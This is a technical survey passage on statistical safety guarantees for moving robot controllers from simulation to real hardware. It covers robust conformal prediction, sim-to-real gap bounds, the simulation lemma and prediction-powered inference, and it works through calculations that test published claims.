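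Their experiment with coloured MNIST digits gave much tighter certificates. In training, the digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red, and in testing the colours are swapped. The classifier learns to rely on colour, so it does perfectly on the training colours and fails on the swapped ones. Weber and colleagues mixed the two sets in various proportions. If 10% of the images have swapped colours, the squared Hellinger distance is 1 − √0.9 = 0.051, and the bound for a classifier with no errors on the original colours is exactly 10%. The certificate is tight here because a classifier that is wrong on every swapped image is the worst case and reaches that bound.

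They also compared their Hellinger certificate with two Wasserstein certificates, one of them by Sinha and colleagues, on two-dimensional data shifted by a fixed amount. Sinha and colleagues' certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew. Both Wasserstein certificates loosened with larger networks, while the Hellinger certificate hardly depended on network size.

In all of these experiments, the distance was either known from the construction or varied along an axis. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the Hellinger distance from data for realistic problems "remains largely an open problem".

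### Runtime monitors and conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets an allowance for the error in a model's predictions. For a new run from the same distribution, the error stays within the allowance with probability at least 1 − δ. The method ranks the model's errors on K calibration runs from smallest to largest and uses the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the allowance.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses this to predict failures while a robot or aircraft is operating. The engineer writes the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the altitude stays at or above 60 feet for the next 105 time steps". Each run has a robustness value, positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not. For the altitude rule, this value is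 the lowest altitude minus 60 feet, so it works like the stopping margin.

The monitor observes the first part of a run, and a neural network predicts the rest. The monitor subtracts the conformal allowance from the predicted run's robustness to get a lower bound on the true robustness. If the bound is positive, the monitor reports that the run will meet the requirement. The chance that a run gets such a report and then breaks the requirement is at most δ.

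This holds only if the calibration runs come from the same distribution as deployment. When they come from a simulator, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues assume that the divergence between simulation and deployment is at most ε and enlarge the allowance. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues developed this robust form of conformal prediction for the same kind of divergence-based set in *Robust Validation* (2020).

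If the total variation distance between simulation and deployment is at most ε, the probability that the prediction error exceeds the allowance can be at most ε higher in deployment than in simulation. To keep that probability below δ in deployment, the engineer must calibrate at level δ − ε in simulation. If ε is at least δ, no such level exists and the allowance is infinite.

Choosing a different allowance would not help. For any finite allowance, a deployment distribution could match the simulator except for a share ε of runs with errors above the allowance. That distribution is within total variation distance ε of the simulator, so the probability of exceeding the allowance can be at least ε. A monitor with an error rate of one in a million would therefore need a total variation distance below one in a million. If half of that error rate is allotted to the shift, the engineer also needs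 about 2 million calibration runs.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues tested much less demanding guarantees, with δ = 0.2. In an F-16 example, they added random noise to a single simulated flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for deployment. They estimated ε as 0.142, so the calibration level fell from 0.2 to 0.058. With 2,000 calibration runs, the allowance moved from the 1,601st smallest error to the 1,885th. Over 50 repetitions, the robust version of their direct method reached the guaranteed 80% coverage, but the ordinary version did not. Two other, more cautious methods, which also identify which part of the requirement is at risk, reached 80% even without the correction.

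The value of 0.142 refers to the distribution of prediction errors, not to whole flights. The noise is independent at each of the 106 time steps, so the total variation distance between the distributions of whole flights is at least 0.46. With an ε that large, no guarantee at δ = 0.2 is possible. Comparing only the errors makes the guarantee possible, but it requires runs from the deployment distribution, because calculating a prediction error requires knowing how the run ends.

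A second test used a Franka robot arm that carries a box past a human inspector and must move slowly near the person. The calibration and deployment runs both came from NVIDIA's Isaac Sim simulator and differed only in the range of starting positions for the box, which moved by 1 cm in two directions. This puts 9.75% of the new starting positions outside the old range, so the chi-square and KL divergences between the two sets of starting positions are infinite, while the total variation distance is only 0.0975.

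For prediction errors, the estimated total variation distance was 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the two cautious ones. The cautious methods covered more than 80% of test runs. The data included only runs in which the arm successfully placed the box, so the results exclude failed grasps.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues estimated these values of ε by fitting smooth curves to the errors of 800 runs from each distribution (1,000 for the F-16) and measuring the difference between the curves. The estimates have no confidence limit. They used them to check the method and suggested that in practice ε could be a tuning parameter. An engineer who had those 800 deployment runs could calibrate on them directly with ordinary conformal prediction, which needs no ε and only four runs for a finite allowance at δ = 0.2.

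### How recent studies chose the radius

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extended the monitors to swarms of drones, including the case where one drone deliberately ignores its instructions. They write that ε is often not known exactly in advance and treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious, as engineers do in robust control.

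Other papers prove a similar loss of coverage and take the radius as given. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) shows that a guarantee of 1 − α falls to 1 − α − ρ under a total variation shift of ρ. The usual guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. The paper also gives a version for one particular calibration set, which loses another 3.5 percentage points with 1,500 calibration runs and 95% confidence.

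*C-GRPO* (2026) proves the same additive loss for a language model calibrated on school mathematics problems. On much harder science questions, the model's measured coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum, but that result does not give a radius for the next set of questions. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) assumes a bounded divergence in a monitor that overrides a learned controller when the worst predicted robustness is negative.

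*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the two densities, and uses optimal transport and unlabelled data instead. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) combines the two kinds of limit by letting most runs change by up to a fixed distance and a small share change by any amount. This resembles the earlier bound for braking margins with a few exceptions allowed, and it has the same weakness for rare failures, because every run in that small share counts as a possible failure.

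Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, give the most explicit account of choosing a radius. They accept that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. Their simulated car must avoid two moving obstacles whose behaviour changes across ten environments. A generative model trained on five of these environments produces artificial prediction errors that match the obstacles' observed sideways speed. This reduces the shift that the radius has to cover.

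They set the remaining radius either by estimating it from a few runs in the new environment or by using a formula. The formula combines the generative model's accuracy at predicting noise on held-out data with constants describing the model's smoothness. It bounds a root-mean-square displacement, but the experiments use a set defined by the largest displacement, which a root-mean-square limit does not control on its own. With δ = 0.1, both versions met the 90% coverage target and had almost no collisions in all ten environments. A car that planned its whole path in advance, with a fixed calibration set and no correction, collided often.

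When no runs from a new environment are available, Rahaman and colleagues use data from the most similar known environments. The ten environments differ by small, regular steps, which favours this approach. On real roads, a developer would also have to show that unrecorded conditions resemble the recorded ones.

Some methods avoid choosing a radius but give a different kind of assurance. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares robust conformal prediction with adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the allowance as new errors arrive. The adaptive method works under any shift, but its guarantee is slightly weaker. Rahaman and colleagues describe such guarantees as averages over time that do not ensure safety at each moment. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests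 tracking how unusual each new observation is compared with earlier data, so that the engineer can separate old data from new as evidence of a shift grows. Such an alarm can show that the simulator's distribution no longer applies, but a one-in-a-million failure may happen before there is enough evidence to trigger it.

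## A quadruped and small wheeled robots with a measured model error

A bound from an ambiguity set needs a radius, and most of the studies above assumed one or tuned it. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured one on physical robots. They started a robot and a simple model of it from the same state, gave both the same command, and recorded how far apart the two were one step later. They then tested their controllers on the model with added disturbances no larger than the largest difference. They bound the maximum one-step error, and such a bound transfers to failure rates much better than a bound on the average error does, as the braking example showed.

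### One step at a time

The model is a unicycle, a point with a position and a heading, controlled by a forward speed and a turning rate. It represents two kinds of robot: the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a remote-access laboratory at Georgia Tech, and a quadruped. A step lasts 0.033 seconds for the wheeled robots and 0.1 seconds for the quadruped. The quadruped's walking controller updates its legs 100 times during each step, but the comparison uses only the position and heading at the end of the step.

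For each sample, the researchers drove the robot to within 0.1 m of a random position and then sent it a random command. They held the command for 50 steps on the wheeled robots and for one second on the quadruped so that consecutive samples would be nearly independent.

Let Λ be the largest difference in N samples. With confidence at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new sample's difference is at most Λ with probability at least 1 − ε. To see why, let L be the level that a share ε of all possible differences exceeds. Λ can be below L only if all N sampled differences are, which has probability (1 − ε)^N. The rule of three uses the same calculation, with a failure in place of a difference above Λ. For ε = 0.01, 299 samples give 95% confidence.

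Akella and colleagues derive the theorem from scenario optimisation, a method for problems with infinitely many constraints. An engineer wants to choose d numbers at the lowest cost, subject to a constraint for every sample that could occur. The method enforces only the constraints from N random samples. If the problem is convex and has a unique solution, the probability that the solution violates more than a share ε of all constraints is at most

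the sum, for i from 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. Here the only number to choose is Λ, so d = 1 and the sum is (1 − ε)^N. A gap that varied with the robot's state through six fitted coefficients would need 1,049 samples instead of 299.

The uncertain model takes the unicycle's predicted next state and adds a disturbance drawn uniformly from all those of size at most Λ. The researchers run a controller on this model in random scenarios and record a safety value for each run. By the same theorem, if 299 runs are all safe, at most 1% of runs on the uncertain model are unsafe, with 95% confidence.

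### Fifty hardware trials without a failure

On the Robotarium, 600 samples gave Λ = 0.198, which covers 99.5% of samples with 95% confidence. The researchers collected 2,400 samples in all, and 0.198 exceeded their 99.5th percentile. For the quadruped, they took 100 samples, enough to cover 97%.

The figure of 0.198 combines errors in position and heading, so it mixes metres and radians. A wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.2 m/s can drive at most 0.0066 m in one step. A position error of 0.198 m would be 30 times that distance, so most of the figure is probably heading error.

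The wheeled robot had to reach one of three goals on an 8 × 5 grid with ten fixed obstacles and three moving ones. The quadruped had one goal and five fixed obstacles on a 5 × 5 grid. A run was unsafe if the robot hit anything within 200 steps. For each robot, the researchers tried at least ten sets of controllers until one had, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 1% on the uncertain model.

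As with Vincent and colleagues' 100 policies, picking one controller out of ten lowers that confidence, in this case to as little as 60%. Requiring 528 safe runs from each controller, instead of 299, would bring it back to 95%. This is a minor problem because simulated runs are easy to produce, and the researchers later ran each chosen controller through 20,000 scenarios.

They then ran the controllers on the robots without further tuning. All 40 trials on the Robotarium and all 10 on the quadruped succeeded. With 95% confidence, these trials alone bound the real failure rate at 7.2% for the Robotarium and 26% for the quadruped.

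The paper claims more for the method, namely an "arbitrarily high probability of realizing desired safe behavior on system hardware". Its theorems do not establish this. One of them covers a single random step of the real robot, and another covers whole runs of the uncertain model. A bound on the real failure rate would have to combine the two. If every step of a real run stays within Λ, the run is one that the uncertain model could have produced, so

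real failure rate ≤ probability that some step leaves the gap + highest failure rate of the model under any disturbances within the gap.

The samples do not bound the first term for a particular controller, and uniform disturbances do not give the second.

### The states a controller visits

The theorem applies to states and commands drawn from the same distribution as the samples, which come from random positions with random commands. A controller's states and commands follow a different distribution. For example, it may steer hard next to an obstacle or pass repeatedly through one narrow space.

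Suppose that 0.5% of the samples fall in such a narrow space and that the controller spends 10% of its steps there. The Robotarium theorem allows 0.5% of samples to exceed Λ, and all of these could lie in that space, so up to 10% of the controller's steps could exceed Λ. The factor of 20 between these percentages is the density ratio again. If the controller visits some states up to 20 times as often as the sampling procedure does, ε can grow by the same factor.

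The quadruped's model ignores its legs, so the same position, heading and command can produce different errors depending on which feet are on the ground. Choosing positions at random does not ensure that the legs take the same range of postures as in a real task.

Akella and colleagues assume that a suitable sampling distribution exists and expect much future work to go into designing one. Sampling from the controller's own runs on the robot would remove the mismatch, but those runs would also show directly how often the controller fails.

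### A hundred steps in one run

Even if the samples matched the controller's states perfectly, the guarantee would cover only one step. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of 100 steps falls outside the gap is at most 100 times the probability for one step, however the steps are related. At ε = 0.01, this bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is vacuous.

The experiments used runs of up to 200 steps. At 0.5% per step, the union bound for the Robotarium over 200 steps is also 1. If the model error exceeded the gap independently at each step and at exactly that rate, 63% of 200-step runs would contain at least one such step. At the quadruped's 3% per step, 99.8% would. The tests on the uncertain model do not cover those runs, though exceeding the gap does not necessarily mean hitting an obstacle.

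A lower ε requires more samples. For runs of 100 steps and 95% confidence, the counts are:

| Bound on the chance that a run leaves the gap | ε per step | Samples without a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (vacuous) | 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | about 30,000 |
| One in a million | 0.00000001 | about 300 million |

Direct testing needs the same number of steps. By the rule of three, a bound of one in a million requires 3 million complete runs without a failure, or 300 million steps. In general, both methods need about 3H/p steps to bound the failure probability at p for runs of H steps.

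The gap samples take longer to collect because the robot has to move between them. At the Robotarium, holding each command for 50 steps takes 1.65 seconds, so 300 million samples would take nearly 16 years, not counting the drive to each new position. Three million complete runs of 100 steps would take about 115 days of driving.

The gap method does have two advantages. The robot can collect samples in an empty arena, with no risk of a crash, and the same samples can serve many controllers if they cover the states those controllers visit.

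*Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) compares whole simulated and real runs of a Unitree A1 quadruped, which avoids the accumulation of one-step errors. The method searches for the test condition with the lowest average robustness (the margin by which a run meets its requirement) in simulation, and for the condition in which simulated and real robustness differ most on average. Subtracting this largest average difference from the lowest simulated average gives a lower limit on the real robot's average robustness in any of the test conditions. The guarantee also assumes a known limit on how irregularly these averages vary with the conditions.

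Average robustness can be positive even if some runs fail, and a limit on the average difference gives only a loose bound on the failure rate, as with the braking margins. Even if every simulated run had a robustness of at least 10 cm, bounding the failure rate at one in a million would require an average difference of at most 0.0001 mm.

### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning has a standard result on how one-step errors build up, known as the simulation lemma. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, state it for a simulator and a real robot and trace it to work by Kearns and others from around 2000. The assumption is that, for every state and action, the simulated and real distributions of the next state differ by at most ε in total variation distance. For failure rates over H steps, the result is

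|real failure rate − simulated failure rate| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the argument behind the middle expression. If "failed" is a state that the robot never leaves, then failing within H steps means being in that state at step H. The simulated and real distributions differ by at most ε after one step, so they share at least 1 − ε of their probability. At least a fraction 1 − ε of that shared part stays shared after each further step, which leaves at least (1 − ε)^H after H steps. The failure rates can differ only through the part that is not shared, so they differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

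*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) splits the lemma into two parts. The first part bounds the difference in performance by the distance between the distributions of whole trajectories, as in the simplest bound of the first section. The second breaks that difference into errors at each step.

No smaller bound follows from ε alone. In a version of Lobel and Parr's example, the simulated robot never fails, while the real one fails with probability ε at each step, so its failure rate over H steps is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^H.

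Lobel and Parr's bound improves on the older lemma mainly when ε is large. In the usual setting, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and later rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward cannot exceed 100. At ε = 0.05, the older lemma bounds the error at 495, while their bound is 83. The two are nearly equal for very small ε, so the newer bound does not help with low failure rates. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training simulators differently, not from a tighter analysis.

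Keeping the two failure rates within one in a million of each other over 100 steps requires an ε of about one in 100 million. The unicycle model cannot meet any such limit because it is deterministic, which makes the total variation distance at each step 1. The method of Akella and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring agreement only to within Λ, but a guarantee then has to allow for every disturbance up to that size.

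A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the largest one-step distance with an average over the states and actions that the controller visits in the simulator. An engineer can therefore generate those states without the robot and measure the error only there. The robot must still be able to start from each of them, including those in which it is moving fast or is close to an obstacle.

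Wagenmaker and colleagues assume that some ε exists but not that its value is known. Over H steps, the best policy in simulation then earns a total real reward within 2H²ε of the best possible. For 100 steps with rewards of at most 1, this guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.005. In their experiment with a Franka robot arm, a policy trained in simulation to push a puck failed in all six real trials. They then trained exploratory policies in simulation, ran them on the arm, and used the resulting data to train a new policy, which succeeded in all six trials.

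### Errors that keep pushing in the same direction

Disturbances drawn uniformly mostly cancel out over a run. Suppose a robot drives 100 steps along a corridor with a wall 30 cm to its left, and each step can push it sideways by up to 1 cm. If the pushes are random and uniform in both directions, the total drift has a standard deviation of 5.8 cm, and the robot hits the wall in fewer than one run in a million. If a worn wheel instead pushes it 0.4 cm to the left at every step, which is less than half the allowed maximum, the robot hits the wall at step 75 in every run.

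Steering reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the controller corrects a tenth of the sideways error at each step, random pushes leave the robot about 1.3 cm off course, while a steady push of 1 cm per step moves it towards an offset of 10 cm. With a wall 8 cm away, the robot practically never hits it under random pushes but hits it at step 16 under the steady push.

Akella and colleagues acknowledge that a single step of the uncertain model may not represent the real robot accurately, but they claim that the set of possible next states contains the real one with high probability. That supports a worst-case test, in which the controller must be safe against every sequence of disturbances within the gap. Robust control methods can run this test, and a controller that passes with random disturbances may still fail it. The 50 successful trials suggest that persistent errors were not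 severe on these robots, but they cannot exclude a failure rate of several per cent.

### Gaps that depend on state and command

A single value of Λ also has to cover every step. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes the difference between simulation and reality as many smaller gaps, each caused by a physical effect that the simulator reproduces poorly. If a wheel slips only in fast turns, a value of Λ large enough for those turns is too large for driving straight.

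Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, use a function γ(x, u) that depends on the state x and the command u. They compare a simple mathematical model with a high-fidelity simulator, in three steps:

1. Cover all allowed states with balls of radius r. From the centre of each ball, run the model and the simulator for one step with every allowed command.
2. Fit a function that is at least as large as the observed error at every centre, and otherwise as small as possible.
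3. Add L × r, where L is a Lipschitz constant that limits how fast the error and the fitted function together can change with the state.

Every state is within r of a centre, so the error at any state can exceed the fitted function by at most L × r. This limit covers all states, so it does not depend on which ones a controller visits. It also involves no probability ε that adds up over a run.

Sangeerth and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of "100% correctness", but it depends on L, which they estimate from a finite number of samples. A steeper change between the samples would mean that their estimate is too small. If a robot touches an obstacle, its motion can change abruptly, and then there may be no finite L.

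They tested the method on a pendulum in the PyBullet simulator and on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. A controller designed from the simple model alone let the pendulum leave its permitted range and drove the TurtleBot into an obstacle. Controllers that allowed for γ met both requirements. Reducing r from 0.0110 to 0.0022 lowered the pendulum's largest gap in angular velocity from 0.203 to 0.056. Most of the gap in angle came from the Lipschitz allowance, which raised the constant term of the fitted function from 0.0008 to 0.0076.

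Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, model the gap with a neural network instead of a formula chosen in advance. Their main example is a robot with mecanum wheels, which let it drive sideways. The robot's largest fitted gap in either direction was 0.11, but the network's Lipschitz constant of 10 added another 0.17. In Gazebo, the controller again hit an obstacle without the gap function and reached its goal with it.

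### Noise in the simulator

These two methods assume that the same state and command always lead to the same next state. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap tested a TurtleBot controller based on the 2024 method in a noisy Gazebo simulation, where this assumption fails. Of 1,000 runs from one starting position, 44 ended in a collision. A controller based on their new method had no collisions in 1,000 runs, which bounds its failure rate from that position in Gazebo at 0.3%.

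The new method repeats each simulated step 1,000 times and compares the model with the average result. By Chebyshev's inequality, if one result has a variance of at most M, the average of n results is more than δ from the true mean with probability at most M/(δ²n). For the TurtleBot's position, M was 0.007. The paper gives a bound of 0.28% with δ = 0.01, but the formula gives 7% for that δ and 0.28% for δ = 0.05.

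The paper states the guarantee for all states and commands at once, but the proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and command at a time. With millions of pairs, a 0.28% chance of error for each pair allows thousands of errors. An inequality with exponentially small tails could cover all the pairs with far fewer extra runs than Chebyshev's would need, and the researchers plan to try this kind of analysis.

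The guarantee also covers only the average next state. Suppose a robot must pass between two obstacles, and noise pushes it into the left one in half the runs and the right one in the other half. Its average path goes safely between them, but every run ends in a collision. The absence of collisions in the 1,000 runs is therefore evidence that the theorem doesn't provide.

The published gaps are also large compared with the movement that a controller can command in a single step.

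| Case | Allowed error per step | Largest movement per step in the model |
|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot position, 2024 method | about 0.063 | 0.01 |
| TurtleBot position, 2026 method | about 0.112 | 0.01 |
| Pendulum angle, 2024 method | about 0.0076 | 0.0025 |
| Pendulum angle, 2026 method | about 0.012 | 0.0025 |

If an error of 0.112 always pushed the TurtleBot towards an obstacle, no command could hold it back, because the robot can move only 0.01 in the same time, so no controller can be safe against every disturbance within such a gap. The controllers worked in the simulators, where the errors were evidently much smaller or less persistent. Both papers omit details of the controller design, so it is unclear how a worst-case guarantee could follow from these gaps.

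### A simulator in place of the robot

All three gap-function papers treat PyBullet or Gazebo as the real system, so their results apply to transferring a controller from a simple model to a better simulator. For transfer from that simulator to a real robot, they assume that the simulator closely resembles reality. By the triangle inequality, the simple model's error on a real robot is at most γ plus the high-fidelity simulator's error, so a guarantee for the real robot has to cover the simulator's error too.

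Measuring γ on hardware would be slow. In the 2026 TurtleBot example, the allowed states cover a 4 × 4 area and all headings, and the radius r is 0.017. Dividing the volume of this set by the volume of one ball shows that a full cover needs at least 4.9 million starting states. To try all 441 commands from each state, a real robot would have to make about 2 billion moves of 0.01 seconds each. The moves alone would take 250 days without repeats, or about 680 years with 1,000 repeats, not counting the time to reach each starting state.

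Even in simulation, this comes to some 2 trillion steps. The paper reports 8.7 hours of data collection on one desktop computer, which would require nearly 70 million steps per second. The cover used was probably coarser, or it relied on a shortcut such as assuming that the error is the same everywhere on the floor. That assumption would save much work on a real robot too, but the engineer would have to check it on the real floor.

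## Robot manipulation policies tested in simulation and in a few real trials

A manipulation policy is a controller that turns camera images into the movements of a robot arm. Most studies test a policy on only 20 to 40 real trials, as Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. A simulator can add thousands of simulated ones. The bounds in the earlier cases would need a discrepancy term large enough to cover the worst difference they allow between simulation and reality. An engineer who has some real trials can instead estimate the actual difference, which may be much smaller.

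### Weighting real and simulated errors

Ben-David and colleagues took a first step in this direction in their 2010 paper. They give real errors a weight α and simulated errors a weight 1 − α. The weighted error differs from the real error by 1 − α times the gap between simulation and reality, so their original theorem gives

|weighted error − real error| ≤ (1 − α) × (½ div(S, D) + λ).

At α = 0 this is the original theorem. At α = 1 the discrepancy term disappears, but so does any contribution from simulation. For a finished system with n real trials and unlimited simulation, Hoeffding's inequality gives, at 95% confidence,

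real failure rate ≤ α × (measured real rate + √(1.5/n)) + (1 − α) × (simulated rate + ½ div(S, D) + λ).

This bound is a weighted average of two others, one from real trials alone and one from simulation alone, so it is never smaller than the better of the two. If the discrepancy term is 0.1 and the two measured failure rates are equal, simulation helps only with fewer than about 150 real trials.

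Ben-David and colleagues designed the weighting for training, where an intermediate α can be best because simulated data are also limited. They found a similar threshold in training. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features and a total discrepancy of 0.715, even unlimited source data stop helping once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples. The real data reduce the weight on the discrepancy term, but the method never uses them to measure the discrepancy.

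### Correcting the simulator's average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced in 2023, does measure it. Applied to a robot, the method has four steps.

1. Draw many test conditions at random from the deployment distribution, such as objects and their positions, and recreate each one in the simulator.
2. Choose n of these conditions at random and run the policy on them both in reality and in simulation.
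3. Run the policy on the remaining conditions in simulation only, and average the outcomes.
4. Add the average difference, real minus simulated, over the n pairs.

Suppose the policy fails in 25% of 100,000 simulated runs, and 100 paired trials come out as follows.

| | Simulation fails | Simulation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot fails | 16 | 4 |
| Real robot succeeds | 6 | 74 |

The real robot fails in 20 of the 100 pairs and the simulated one in 22, so the correction lowers the overall simulated failure rate of 25% by 2 percentage points, to an estimate of 23%. The real trials alone would give 20%. The PPI estimate is higher because the paired conditions were slightly easier than average in simulation.

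The estimate is correct on average however bad the simulator is, because any error in the simulated average also enters through the paired simulated outcomes with the opposite sign and cancels.

### How many real trials this saves

Let Y be the real outcome of a pair and F the simulated one, where 1 is a failure and 0 is a success. The variance of the estimated failure rate is Var(Y)/n with real trials alone and Var(Y − F)/n with PPI and unlimited simulation. In the example, these are 0.16/100 and 0.0996/100, so PPI reduces the variance by 38%.

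The method of control variates improves on this by multiplying every simulated outcome by a weight b. The variance becomes

[Var(Y) − 2b Cov(Y, F) + b² Var(F)]/n,

which is smallest when b = Cov(Y, F)/Var(F). It then equals (1 − ρ²) Var(Y)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the paired outcomes. In the example ρ is 0.70 and the best weight is 0.68. The variance falls to 51% of its original value, so 100 pairs are as precise as 196 real trials.

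| Correlation ρ | Variance with the best weight | Variance with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 140% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 2% |

The percentages are relative to real trials alone. The last column assumes that real and simulated outcomes have the same variance. With a weight of 1, a correlation below 0.5 then makes the estimate worse than the one from real trials alone.

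*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the variance for a limited number k of extra simulated runs. The factor becomes 1 − ρ² × k/(k + n), so setting k equal to n gives half of the possible variance reduction.

An engineer also has to estimate the best weight, usually from the same few pairs, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that, for normally distributed outcomes, the weighted method beats real trials alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.14 for 50.

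### A robot arm and 120 toy kitchen items

Badithela and colleagues applied PPI to a Franka Panda arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the simulation-only runs, they used up to about 2,100 models from an existing repository.

The experiments tested two policies. One was a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones, and it was trained only to pick up a tomato. The other was π₀, a general-purpose robot model, fine-tuned on seven objects. Each trial received a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp.

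To raise the correlation between simulated and real results, they used the same random seed in both settings and averaged each simulated result over 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real starting position. Each evaluation used 60 pairs, and they repeated it on 100 random selections from the real data.

| Test | Correlation | Average real score | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
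|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.825 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.983 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

Adding 700 simulated objects to the real trials reduced the average width of the diffusion policy's 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Each of the 60 "pairs" in this test was one object with five real attempts, for a total of 300 real attempts.

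More simulation would not have narrowed the intervals much further, because the 60 differences between real and simulated scores limit the precision. In the last test π₀ almost always succeeded, and the small variations in its real score were unrelated to those in simulation, so the simulator only added noise.

The correlation can also be low for a policy that makes plenty of errors. Luo and colleagues measured how accurately a quadruped followed speed commands, and found a correlation of only 0.07 over 200 pairs. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a network that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, enough for 145 pairs to match 200 real trials. They equate this with 38% more real tests, but that figure excludes the 50 training pairs, which bring the total to 195.

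### Validity with few trials

The intervals of Badithela and colleagues are valid for any number of pairs. They fix the simulator's weight at 1 instead of estimating it, and they use a method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that works for any score with known limits. The intervals are wider as a result. For the diffusion policy, their widths are 0.187 and 0.16, whereas a normal approximation would have given roughly 0.14 and 0.10, but with no guarantee at n = 60.

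Other versions can fail with small samples. Mani and colleagues tested the weighted method on predictions from AlphaFold, a protein-structure model. The predictions correlated at 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. Choosing the weight on one half of the labels and applying it to the other half largely corrected the shortfall, but splitting the labels this way raises the minimum correlation for normal data to 0.35 at n = 20.

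Luo and colleagues base their intervals on an estimated variance, which may be too low by chance. When Badithela and colleagues tested that method on artificial data with a known average, its intervals missed the average too often in some settings, and adding simulated data made them miss it more often.

A later study shows how easily a small sample can make the method look better than it is. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested π₀ and its successor π₀.₅ on a precise grasping task, with three sets of 20 pairs for each policy. For π₀.₅, the success rates from real trials alone ranged from 55% to 75%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. Correction by PPI reduced the standard deviation to 2.6 points for π₀.₅, and from 5.8 to 2.9 points for π₀.

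The paired outcomes do not support such a large improvement. Over all 60 pairs for π₀.₅, both robots succeeded 29 times, only the real one 12 times, only the simulated one 7 times and neither 12 times. With the resulting correlation of 0.32, the correction would reduce the expected standard deviation for 20 pairs only from 10.4 to 9.8 points even with the best weight, and a weight of 1 would increase it to 12.4. Three sets are too few to measure a standard deviation, and the close agreement between the corrected estimates was probably partly luck.

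### What the real trials must represent

Unlike with the earlier bounds, the engineer does not need a divergence, a joint error λ, a density ratio or the radius of an ambiguity set. Errors also do not add up over the steps of a run, as they did for gaps measured one step at a time, because each pair compares two complete runs. The interval is still valid if the simulator is poor, but it is wider.

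The guarantee depends on how the engineer chooses the test conditions. If all the real trials take place in a tidy laboratory, the result applies only to tidy laboratories. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect data from interesting or dangerous situations, which violates the assumption of random sampling.

The simulation-only runs must come from the same distribution too. Badithela and colleagues say that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so they had to take their additional models from elsewhere. In the test with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the additional ones. PPI therefore moves the estimate from 0.825, the average of the real scores, to about 0.78. If the additional objects were harder than those the arm will handle, this correction introduces an error of nearly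 five percentage points, and the interval does not account for it.

A new policy also needs new pairs of simulated and real runs. *X4Val* (2026) addresses this by training a network to predict real results, so engineers can combine real runs of an older policy with simulated runs of a newer one.

### When almost nothing fails

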